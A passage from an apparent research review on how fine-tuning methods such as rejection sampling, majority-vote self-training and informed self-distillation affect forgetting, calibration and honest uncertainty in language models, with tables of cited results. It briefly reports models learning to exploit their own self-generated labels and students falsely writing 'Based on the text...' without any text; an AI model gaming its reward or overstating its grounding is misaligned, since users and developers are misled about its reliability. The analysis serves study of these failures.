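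The mathematical argument starts with filtering out a model's wrong answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer, X, 30% of the time, another correct answer, Y, 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves X with 75% and Y with 25%. The KL from the original model, this time with the new distribution as P, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on answers from a teacher that always writes Y would also make the model always right, but the KL would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

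Of all the distributions that are always right, the filtered one is closest to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats this filtering step, and that under certain conditions it ends at the nearest always-correct policy the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also uses reverse KL, but forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting. Reverse KL did almost as well in the small network (93%).

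*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52. A larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. The experiment with invented places suggests why. The model learned a million random country assignments perfectly in both versions, so its answers to the new questions must have changed greatly in both. Yet it lost 39 points in one version and no more than 4 in the other. KL on the new task can't fully explain forgetting, because it doesn't measure which old facts are close to the new ones.

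None of the main tests in *RL's Razor* isolates truthfulness. The six older benchmarks for its language models include TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but the paper doesn't report that score separately. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) report separate TruthfulQA scores in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where they train four models on a similar tool-use task and compare SFT with the on-policy form of informed self-distillation.

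| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after SFT | TruthfulQA after on-policy | Tool use after SFT | Tool use after on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 52.2% | 58.7% | 60.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5% | 54.1% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 50.8% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 63.9% |

On-policy training preserved TruthfulQA scores in all four models, while SFT lowered them by 0.4 to 6.4 points. But in three of the four, the on-policy version learned less of the new task, and Llama got worse at it than before training (52.6%). Those models' scores may have held up partly because they learned less. Only Qwen3-8B both learned slightly more with on-policy training and kept its score. TruthfulQA is also a poor measure of bluffing, because it tests popular misconceptions rather than obscure facts.

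### An experiment to separate the explanations

A combined test would start with a model that reliably declines to answer questions about invented places. Researchers would fine-tune copies of it on 10,000 new places, varying both the names and the training answers. They would then test each copy on questions about real places that the original model answered correctly, and on questions about invented places that were not in the training data.

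| Training data | If the model learns to guess | If new facts damage old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names with countries | It bluffs about unseen places but still knows real ones | It also gives wrong countries for real places |
| Random identifiers with countries | It bluffs about unseen places | Little changes |
| Invented names with "I don't know" | It declines unseen places and still knows real ones | It also declines real places it used to know |

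The last row is the most useful because relabelling should completely fix a guessing problem. If damage depends on the subject and not the answer, as the invented-place results suggest, the model would still lose knowledge of real places, but it would decline to answer instead of naming the wrong country.

The unseen places should include some with name-like labels and some with random identifiers. If the guessing habit is selective, a model trained on identifiers would guess about new identifiers but not about new names. A short final round of training on unrelated known facts would show whether the lost answers were still stored. Repeating every version with the anchoring penalty would show whether it also preserves the model's willingness to say that it doesn't know.

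## Does training on its own filtered answers make a model overconfident?

Rejection sampling fine-tuning mostly avoids training a model on unfamiliar facts, since a model rarely produces a correct answer it doesn't know. But the method could make the model less honest in another way. If the model answers a question correctly on six attempts out of ten, the filter keeps those six and discards the rest, so the training data contains no sign that the model was unsure.

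### How the method works

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the basic loop. A model writes its reasoning and an answer to each question. The developer keeps the responses with correct answers, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process with the new model. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named a single-round version "rejection sampling fine-tuning". They applied it to school maths problems in five steps:

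1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the dataset's reference solutions.
2. Have that model write 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer or faulty arithmetic.
4. If several of the remaining solutions use the same equations in the same order, keep only one.
5. Add the remaining solutions to the reference solutions, and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the combined set.

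This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter version didn't improve. On average, it solved each training problem in 89 of 100 attempts, but those attempts contained fewer than three different solutions per problem, while the smaller model's contained about five.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe the distribution that such training aims at:

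new probability of a response ∝ reward × old probability.

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong responses disappear and the right ones keep their relative proportions. The paper's method repeats the sampling and training several times. Like STaR, it starts each round of training from the original model. This preserved performance on other tasks much better than continuing from the latest version.

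Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, filtered a model's solutions without using known answers. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each question, and they kept for training every solution that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Accuracy on school maths rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with answers chosen by majority vote both before and after training.

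### Three kinds of question

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three training questions. It usually gets the first question right, gets the second right 60% of the time, and never gets the third right. The table shows the target distribution for each filter.

| | Usually right | Right 60% of the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% right | 60% right, 40% on one wrong answer | 50% on its favourite wrong answer |
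| Attempts that pass a correctness filter | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Target, correctness filter | 100% right | 100% right | No examples |
| Target, majority vote | 100% right | 100% on whichever answer wins | 100% on its favourite wrong answer |

On the second question, the wrong answer wins the vote about 27% of the time if a coin toss settles ties.

The correctness filter does no harm on the training questions, because the model becomes certain of answers that are right. The problem is with new questions, where in the worst case training makes the model certain without making its answers any more accurate. An example could have 300 new questions in three groups of 100. Before training, the model gives its top answer a probability of 90% in the first group, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Those answers are right 90, 60 and 0 times, respectively.

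| | Confidence in the three groups | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90%, 60%, 50% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| After a correctness filter | 100%, 100%, 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| After a majority vote | 100%, 100%, 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row holds only if the new certainty doesn't spread to the hardest questions. If it does spread, the correctness filter does as badly as the majority vote. A real model would also learn something about the task, so its results should be better than these.

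### The hardest questions drop out

A question's share of the filtered data is proportional to how often the model solves it, so the hardest questions contribute least. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a public dataset of filtered solutions to competition maths problems. The hardest of five difficulty levels was the largest group in the original problem set. After filtering, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no solutions, and the level supplied 10.5% of the remaining solutions. GPT-3.5 wrote these solutions for training other models, so hard questions also drop out of filtered data from a teacher model.

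Tong and colleagues' remedy is to keep sampling until every problem has the same number of correct solutions, or until harder problems have more. A 7-billion-parameter maths model given more than 100 attempts per problem solved 90% of a set of test problems at least once. This makes sense for maths, where one good solution can teach a method. For factual questions, it could bring back the problem Schulman described, because an answer that is right once in 100 attempts is probably a lucky guess.

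Zelikman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called rationalization. When the model failed a question, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as though it had never seen the hint. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Neither remedy trains the model to say that it is unsure.

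### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Majority voting works when common answers tend to be right, as they did before training in Huang, Gu and colleagues' experiment. The share of solutions that agreed was a good guide to accuracy, and wrong answers that won the vote usually had less support than right ones. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) helps explain this. It found that the more often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed a maths problem, the more varied its wrong answers were (a correlation of 0.55), which makes it harder for any one of them to win. Huang, Gu and colleagues sampled from their model with much more randomness after training, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

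More votes don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sampled nine solutions to each of 500 competition problems from GPT-4.1-mini and from Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. Training on majority-filtered answers would make the model more certain of the wrong answer on all of these problems.

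*From the Inside Out* (2026) used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning instead of as a filter. Agreement among a Qwen model's answers rose much faster than when the reward was based on the true answers, but accuracy didn't keep up. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

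*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports more favourable results. Training on majority votes corrected a model's wrong majority answers to test problems about three times as often as resampling alone did. Wrong votes may act partly as random noise that averages out over many questions, since flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of training. Training on true answers still gave better final results, and training on votes mainly made single answers agree more often with the majority.

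Vote shares also make a poor target for stated confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trained a model to state the share of its ten sampled answers that agreed, and its ECE was 0.432. When the target was instead the probability the model gave to its answer being true, ECE was 0.050. The paper attributes this difference to the model inheriting the calibration of its target. But the vote shares had an ECE of only 0.093, so something in the training must have made the error much larger.

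### Confidence over rounds of revision

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied calibration over repeated rounds of self-improvement. In each round, a model wrote feedback on its answer and then revised it. They compared three methods:

- Plain prompting.
- Prompting the model to reason step by step first.
- Fine-tuning the model beforehand on a dataset of self-corrections.

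They used Llama-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

They report that ECE generally rose from round to round, though they show this in charts and give few exact values. Llama-2's ECE was worst with plain prompting, where it came close to 0.7. Both models' most confident answers became less accurate between the first and fifth rounds. Fine-tuning made calibration worse in the DeepSeek-trained model but improved it in Llama-2.

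Huang, Li and colleagues corrected much of the miscalibration by recalibrating once, after the last round. Recalibrating before the first round or after every round left expected calibration error fairly high, and for Llama-2 both were worse than not recalibrating. The paper's abstract describes recalibration after every round as the most effective, but the detailed results and the conclusion support waiting until the end.

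This is only indirect evidence about training a model on its own answers, because the first two methods never changed the model's weights and the third trained it on an existing dataset. The rising confidence may have more to do with models' tendency to accept answers that appear as their own.

### Five rounds of training without a filter

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly retrained a model on its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, and they fine-tuned it on all of its answers, both right and wrong. The resulting model then answered the same questions, and they repeated the process for five rounds in total. They tested every version on 600 multiple-choice questions.

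They separate two ways confidence can go wrong. The first is a general shift, in which the model becomes more or less confident about everything. A single number called a temperature can largely correct this by dividing the scores behind the model's probabilities. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a 90/10 split between two answers into 75/25. The second is a loss of discrimination, which a temperature can't generally repair.

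The original model was overconfident, with 96% average confidence and 57% accuracy. Any change that made it less sure would have lowered its ECE, even if its confidence became no more informative. Sumit and colleagues therefore chose a temperature that calibrated the original model, applied the same temperature after round five, and measured how far average confidence had moved from accuracy, a gap they call drift.

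After five rounds of standard training, accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) had barely changed, but the model had become about five points too confident (drift of +0.049). Among the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

They corrected most of the general shift without using any right answers. For each version, they chose the temperature that made its average uncertainty on the test questions match the calibrated original's. In all but one of the variants they tried, this brought ECE within 0.010 of the ECE achieved with a temperature fitted to the right answers.

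### Why repetition makes a model more certain

Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to make it more certain. Suppose it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. A training step on A raises A's score in proportion to 1 − 0.6, and a step on B lowers it in proportion to 0.6. The average push on A's score is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

The same is true of any set of answers if the model samples from its exact probabilities, because those probabilities always add up to 1:

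Σ p(y) × ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

A correctness filter breaks this balance. If A is right, the filter discards every B, and the average push on A becomes 0.24.

Sumit and colleagues used no such filter, but their standard loop broke the balance in two other ways. It trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the model had already moved towards that answer. It also used top-p sampling, a common setting that here limited the model to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of at least 0.95, the model always writes it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds, so the problem grew as the model became more certain.

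They tracked this through entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, on the answers it wrote for training.

| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

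The third and fourth rows have the same number of training steps, so the advantage of a single pass isn't just a result of training less. Repetition caused most of the loss of entropy, and top-p sampling caused the rest.

Sumit and colleagues advise developers to train on each self-generated answer once and to sample without cutting off unlikely tokens. The calibration results support the first recommendation better than the second. One pass with top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens, left the model almost calibrated, with a drift of −0.017. One pass with exact sampling left it underconfident by 0.073, although that was a single run.

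### Better ranking and the right level of confidence

None of the other remedies both improved discrimination and kept confidence at the right level. The table shows some of the results after five rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUROC | Drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
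| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. It improved the ranking of answers but made the model underconfident, which adjusting the temperature largely corrected. After this correction, AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard training with the same correction. The gain may come partly from focal loss training the model less strongly. Before the correction, its AUROC was only 0.022 higher than that of the run with half the answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

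Sumit and colleagues also kept only the half of the answers the model was most confident about. Drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the majority-vote results, since both filters favour answers the model was already likely to give.

These experiments used one small model and measured confidence only on multiple-choice questions. They also did not filter answers for correctness, so they can't show how repetition and filtering combine.

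### Keeping wrong answers to teach confidence

A developer can filter out wrong answers and still use them to teach the model when to be unsure. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, do this with CalibSFT. It is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, because low confidence is hard to teach that way to a model that almost never states it. In the three models they checked, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. They prove that the strength with which this training can push a confidence value up or down is at most proportional to how often the model already states that value.

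CalibSFT works as follows:

1. The model writes 50 responses to each training question.
2. Each response gets a target confidence like DCPO's, halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result (1 or 0).
3. The developer selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model trains on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses, but on the confidence statement in all of them.

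On the question the model gets right 60% of the time, the targets are again 0.80 and 0.30, which average 0.60 over all its responses. The question it never solves is now in the data, with a target of 0. If the model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it will learn to output 0.80 60% of the time and 0.30 otherwise. Its confidence is then correct on average but not for individual answers.

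Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight of other questions. RLCR is the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues introduced.

| Training | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
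| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone more than halved ECE on maths and improved discrimination. On other subjects, ECE also fell by almost half, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, got worse. The model had become less confident in general without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Adding RLCR made up for the loss in AUROC. Four other calibration-based reinforcement learning methods also had better ECE and AUROC on both groups of tests when they started from CalibSFT, and their average accuracy was slightly higher.

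Xie and colleagues' SFT data also combined the model's own filtered answers with correctness labels for both right and wrong answers. ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.030 on maths and from 0.255 to 0.050 on trivia, while AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.897 on maths and from 0.829 to 0.908 on trivia. A model fine-tuned on its own filtered answers can therefore still be well calibrated if the training data also labels which of its answers were wrong.

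### Own data, filtering or repetition

The fact that the model wrote the answers is the least likely cause of overconfidence. Training a model on its own answers does not consistently make it more certain if the answers are sampled exactly and used once. In the one run that tested this, entropy stayed flat for five rounds. Repetition does make a model overconfident, but the effect was modest in Sumit and colleagues' experiment, and changing the temperature corrected most of it.

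Filtering should have a stronger effect, because it removes the answers that would balance the ones it keeps. There is fairly direct evidence that filtering by majority vote raises agreement without a matching rise in accuracy, but the case for correctness filters is still mainly mathematical. CalibSFT and the method of Xie and colleagues both filtered the answers but also trained confidence directly, so their results don't isolate the effect of filtering.

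The missing experiment would compare training a student on its own answers with training it on a teacher's, using the same correctness filter for both. Both sets should cover the same questions, with the same number of answers to each, and the student should train on every answer once. Unfiltered versions of both sets would show how much of any change came from the filter. Researchers would need to measure accuracy, AUROC and drift on new questions.

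The main comparison should use only questions that both models sometimes solve. Otherwise, a stronger teacher would supply answers to questions the student never gets right, and the comparison would mix the effect of who wrote the answers with the effect of unfamiliar facts. If the student became equally overconfident after training on either model's filtered answers, switching to a teacher would not help, and developers should instead change how they use the rejected answers.

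## What a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer

Rejection sampling discards a model's failed attempts, whereas informed self-distillation also uses them for training. The student writes all the text it trains on, and its teacher is the same model with the solution or some other help in its prompt. This can still make the student less honest, because it may learn to sound as certain as a teacher that has seen the solution, though its own knowledge often doesn't justify that certainty.

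### One attempt and two prompts

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a request for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n.

1. The student, Qwen3-8B, receives the request and writes a function whose output includes n.
2. Feedback arrives, telling the model to leave n out.
3. The teacher receives the request, the feedback and the student's function, and computes its own probabilities at each token of the function.
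4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In this example the two sets of probabilities differed at only a few tokens, around the mistake. The loss uses reverse KL:

loss = average over student answers y of Σ KL( student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where x is the question, z is the extra information, and the sum runs over the positions t in the answer. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore z.

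Three versions appeared in January 2026. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), Hübotter and colleagues introduced SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), and Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*.

| Method | Extra information for the teacher | Teacher's weights | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | An expert's demonstration | Running average of the student's | Forward KL |
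| SDPO | One of the student's own correct attempts, or feedback such as an error message | Running average, or a mix with the original model | Jensen–Shannon |
| OPSD | A reference solution | Frozen original model | Jensen–Shannon |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. Reverse KL is the textbook form, but all three groups settled on something else.

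Shenfeld and colleagues noticed a small failure of honesty in their student models, which sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. The students learned this from a teacher that had a passage in its prompt and could truthfully begin that way. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly stopped this, though the researchers call it a heuristic fix.

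### A student that is right 40% of the time

The same thing can happen with confidence. Suppose a student gets a kind of chemistry question right 40% of the time and has to end each answer with a stated confidence, which for simplicity can only be 0.4 or 1.0. The teacher has a worked solution that ends "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher gives 1.0 a probability of 98%.

| | Writes 0.4 | Writes 1.0 | Training loss at this token | Brier score in use |
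|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly honest student | 90% | 10% | 3.20 | 0.28 |
| Student that matches the teacher | 2% | 98% | 0 | 0.59 |

Lower is better in both of the last two columns, so training favours the student whose stated confidence is worse.

*The Illusion of Certainty* attributes overconfidence in self-distilled models to this mismatch and gives three propositions in support. The first is that the student can't predict the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, because that chance depends on what the teacher has seen. If half of all hints raised the teacher's chance to 70% and half lowered it to 10%, the student's best guess would be the average, 40%, which is also its own success rate without a hint.

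The second proposition is that useful extra information makes the teacher's probabilities more concentrated on average. A student that would use each of two methods half the time might train against a teacher that has seen one of them and gives it a 95% probability. The third is that developers supply solutions and successful attempts rather than hints picked at random. The teacher's average success rate is therefore well above 40%, and a student that adopts that rate as its own confidence will be too confident.

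The paper calls overconfidence "a mathematical consequence" of the method, but the propositions don't establish that. They concern how often the teacher would be right if it wrote the answer. In training, the student writes the answer, and a teacher with the solution could check it. Such a teacher would favour high confidence after the 40% of answers that are right and low confidence after the rest, which would give the student roughly the right average confidence. The push towards certainty comes from a teacher that repeats the 1.0 in its prompt without checking the answer. Experiments would have to show whether real teachers do this. The second proposition also relies on reverse KL to explain why the student sharpens. Under forward KL, a student whose teachers had seen different solutions to similar questions could keep an even split.

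### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use. Each response ended with a stated confidence. The gap in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
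| Qwen, tools | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo, science | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo, tools | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the original model. According to the paper's text, the gap between confidence and accuracy also grew, but its table shows the gap shrinking in all eight, because accuracy rose more than confidence. ECE and the Brier score also improved under SDFT in all four settings. The models were badly overconfident before training and somewhat less so afterwards.

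Results were more mixed for discrimination, which the paper measures as the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Under SDFT it fell in two of the four settings, from 0.488 to 0.397 for Olmo on science and from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen on tools, and rose in the other two. The 0.085 looks worse than it is because this measure gives no credit for ties, while AUROC gives half. With average confidence at 99.6%, nearly every answer must have stated about the same number. A model that always says 1.0 gives no useful confidence information, but it doesn't rank wrong answers above right ones. It scores 0 on this measure and 0.50 on AUROC.

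SDPO raised this measure in all four settings. A comparison with GRPO, which has no teacher, also fits poorly with the paper's explanation. SDPO had lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four settings, but worse discrimination in three of the four. If the teacher's extra information were the main cause of miscalibration, GRPO should have done clearly better than SDPO.

The best evidence for a growing gap between confidence and accuracy comes from a transfer test. After SDFT training on tool use, Qwen answered 36.7% of science questions correctly, up from 31.0% for the original model, but its ECE also rose, from 0.587 to 0.599. Confidence apparently rose slightly more than accuracy on a subject the training didn't cover. The difference is tiny, and the main finding is still that stated confidence saturates near 100%.

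### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The paper's remedy, CaOPD, leaves the teacher in charge of the reasoning and takes the confidence from the student's record:

1. The student answers the question several times, and a checker counts the right answers. Suppose it gets 3 out of 8, or 0.375.
2. The student writes another answer with a stated confidence.
3. The software overwrites that confidence with 0.375, and does the same to any confidence in the teacher's prompt.
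4. Training applies the usual loss to the revised text.

SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so the first step requires little extra computation. The table shows each measure without and then with the change.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Right ranked strictly above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen, science | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| SDFT, Qwen, tools | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
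| SDFT, Olmo, science | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| SDFT, Olmo, tools | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| SDPO, Qwen, science | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| SDPO, Qwen, tools | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| SDPO, Olmo, science | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| SDPO, Olmo, tools | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

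Calibration and discrimination improved in every row, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points, whereas RLCR lowered it by several points in the same tests. These results are stronger evidence than the propositions because they show that a developer can change what the student learns about its own reliability without changing what it learns about chemistry.

For Qwen on tools, SDFT with the change brought average confidence within 0.7 points of accuracy, but ECE was still 0.228 because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others offset each other only in the average. The target is also the same for every answer to a question. If the student solves a question three times in eight, all of its answers to that question get 0.375, so the model learns which questions are hard for it but isn't directly trained to spot a bad answer.

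### Doubt during the reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before they settle on an answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 maths problems that the model usually failed, and varied how much of the solution it could see. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

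| In the prompt | Right | Tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Model's own answer, written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

A teacher model that has read the solution has little reason for doubt, so it isn't dishonest when it writes confidently. This becomes a problem when a student learns to write the same way without the solution. After SDPO training with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the model's score on the AIME24 maths competition fell by about 40%. It fell less when the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning. Updating the teacher during training made the decline worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.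 GRPO raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

In a version with ordinary SFT, Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers unaided, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Both sets were correct and came from the same model, so neither correctness nor source explains the difference. But the guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this experiment can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working.

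Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested the effect of expressing doubt more directly. They told each of five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. All five did worse on AIME24. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% (24 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems). They also tested adding doubt, by cutting off failed attempts partway through and having the model continue. More attempts reached the correct answer when they inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" than when the model resumed from the same point without one, although the remark gave no clue to what was wrong.

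So written doubt helps a model find its mistakes, but it is a poor signal to a reader that the reasoning is wrong. When reasoning models stopped to recheck a step without having seen an error, the reasoning was wrong only 24% of the time on average. Neither paper measured the confidence that models report with their final answers. The papers document a loss of self-checking, which will lead to more false answers but isn't the same as a loss of calibration.

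The decline isn't inevitable either. Zhao, Xie and colleagues gave their OPSD teacher full reference solutions, and Qwen3-8B's AIME24 score rose from 75.2% to 77.5%. They report the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a later fall. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model using medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers kept most of their length, going from 4,612 tokens to 4,180. That agrees with the table above, where a solution without its reasoning removed little doubt.

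Kim and colleagues also explain why SDPO did well in chemistry. That dataset has six main types of question, and the test questions are of the same types, so a student model can stop expressing doubt without much risk. The maths training set had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used different problems. When they trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems with much shorter answers. But the smaller the training set, the more SDPO harmed performance on new competitions.

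### How one solution crowds out another

SDPO can also make a model repeat itself. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trace this to the way it picks the teacher's extra information. A correct attempt chosen at random will usually use the model's favourite method, and a teacher that has just seen that method gives higher probability to answers that resemble it. They show that the best policy under this objective is

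new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp( average of ln[teacher's probability / old probability] / (1 + β) ),

where β sets the penalty for leaving the original model and the average is over the demonstrations. Under reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, the exponent contains the reward instead. Two correct answers have the same reward, so their relative odds don't change.

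Suppose algebra and geometry are both correct ways to solve a problem, and a model solves it by algebra three times as often as by geometry. Three quarters of the correct demonstrations will then use algebra. If seeing a method multiplies the teacher's odds of using it by four, the average log-ratio favours algebra by 0.75 × ln 4 − 0.25 × ln 4, or ln 2. With β at zero, training raises the odds of algebra from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. If training starts again from there with fresh demonstrations, the odds reach about 16 to 1.

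Nicolicioiu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each science question in their tests. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that were to questions the model never got right, and is calculated from the other two columns.

| | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 | Errors on questions never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 78% |
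| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% | 42% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% | 79% |

The self-distilled models are right more often on a single attempt, slightly in some cases and clearly in others, but when they get a question wrong, they tend to get it wrong on further attempts too. This matters for honesty because consistent errors make agreement among a model's answers a less informative measure of its confidence. However, these figures don't show whether the model repeated the same wrong option or chose different ones.

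In a path-finding task, students ended up with equally little variety however diverse the demonstrations given to the teacher from other models were. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts up to 128, which is evidence against a collapse in variety. But they compared SDFT with the original model and SFT, not with reinforcement learning, so the two results can both be true.

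### A teacher that knows when to abstain

The extra information can be an instruction rather than a solution. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) gave the teacher a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question contained enough information and to abstain if it didn't. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student and had no extra information about the question itself.

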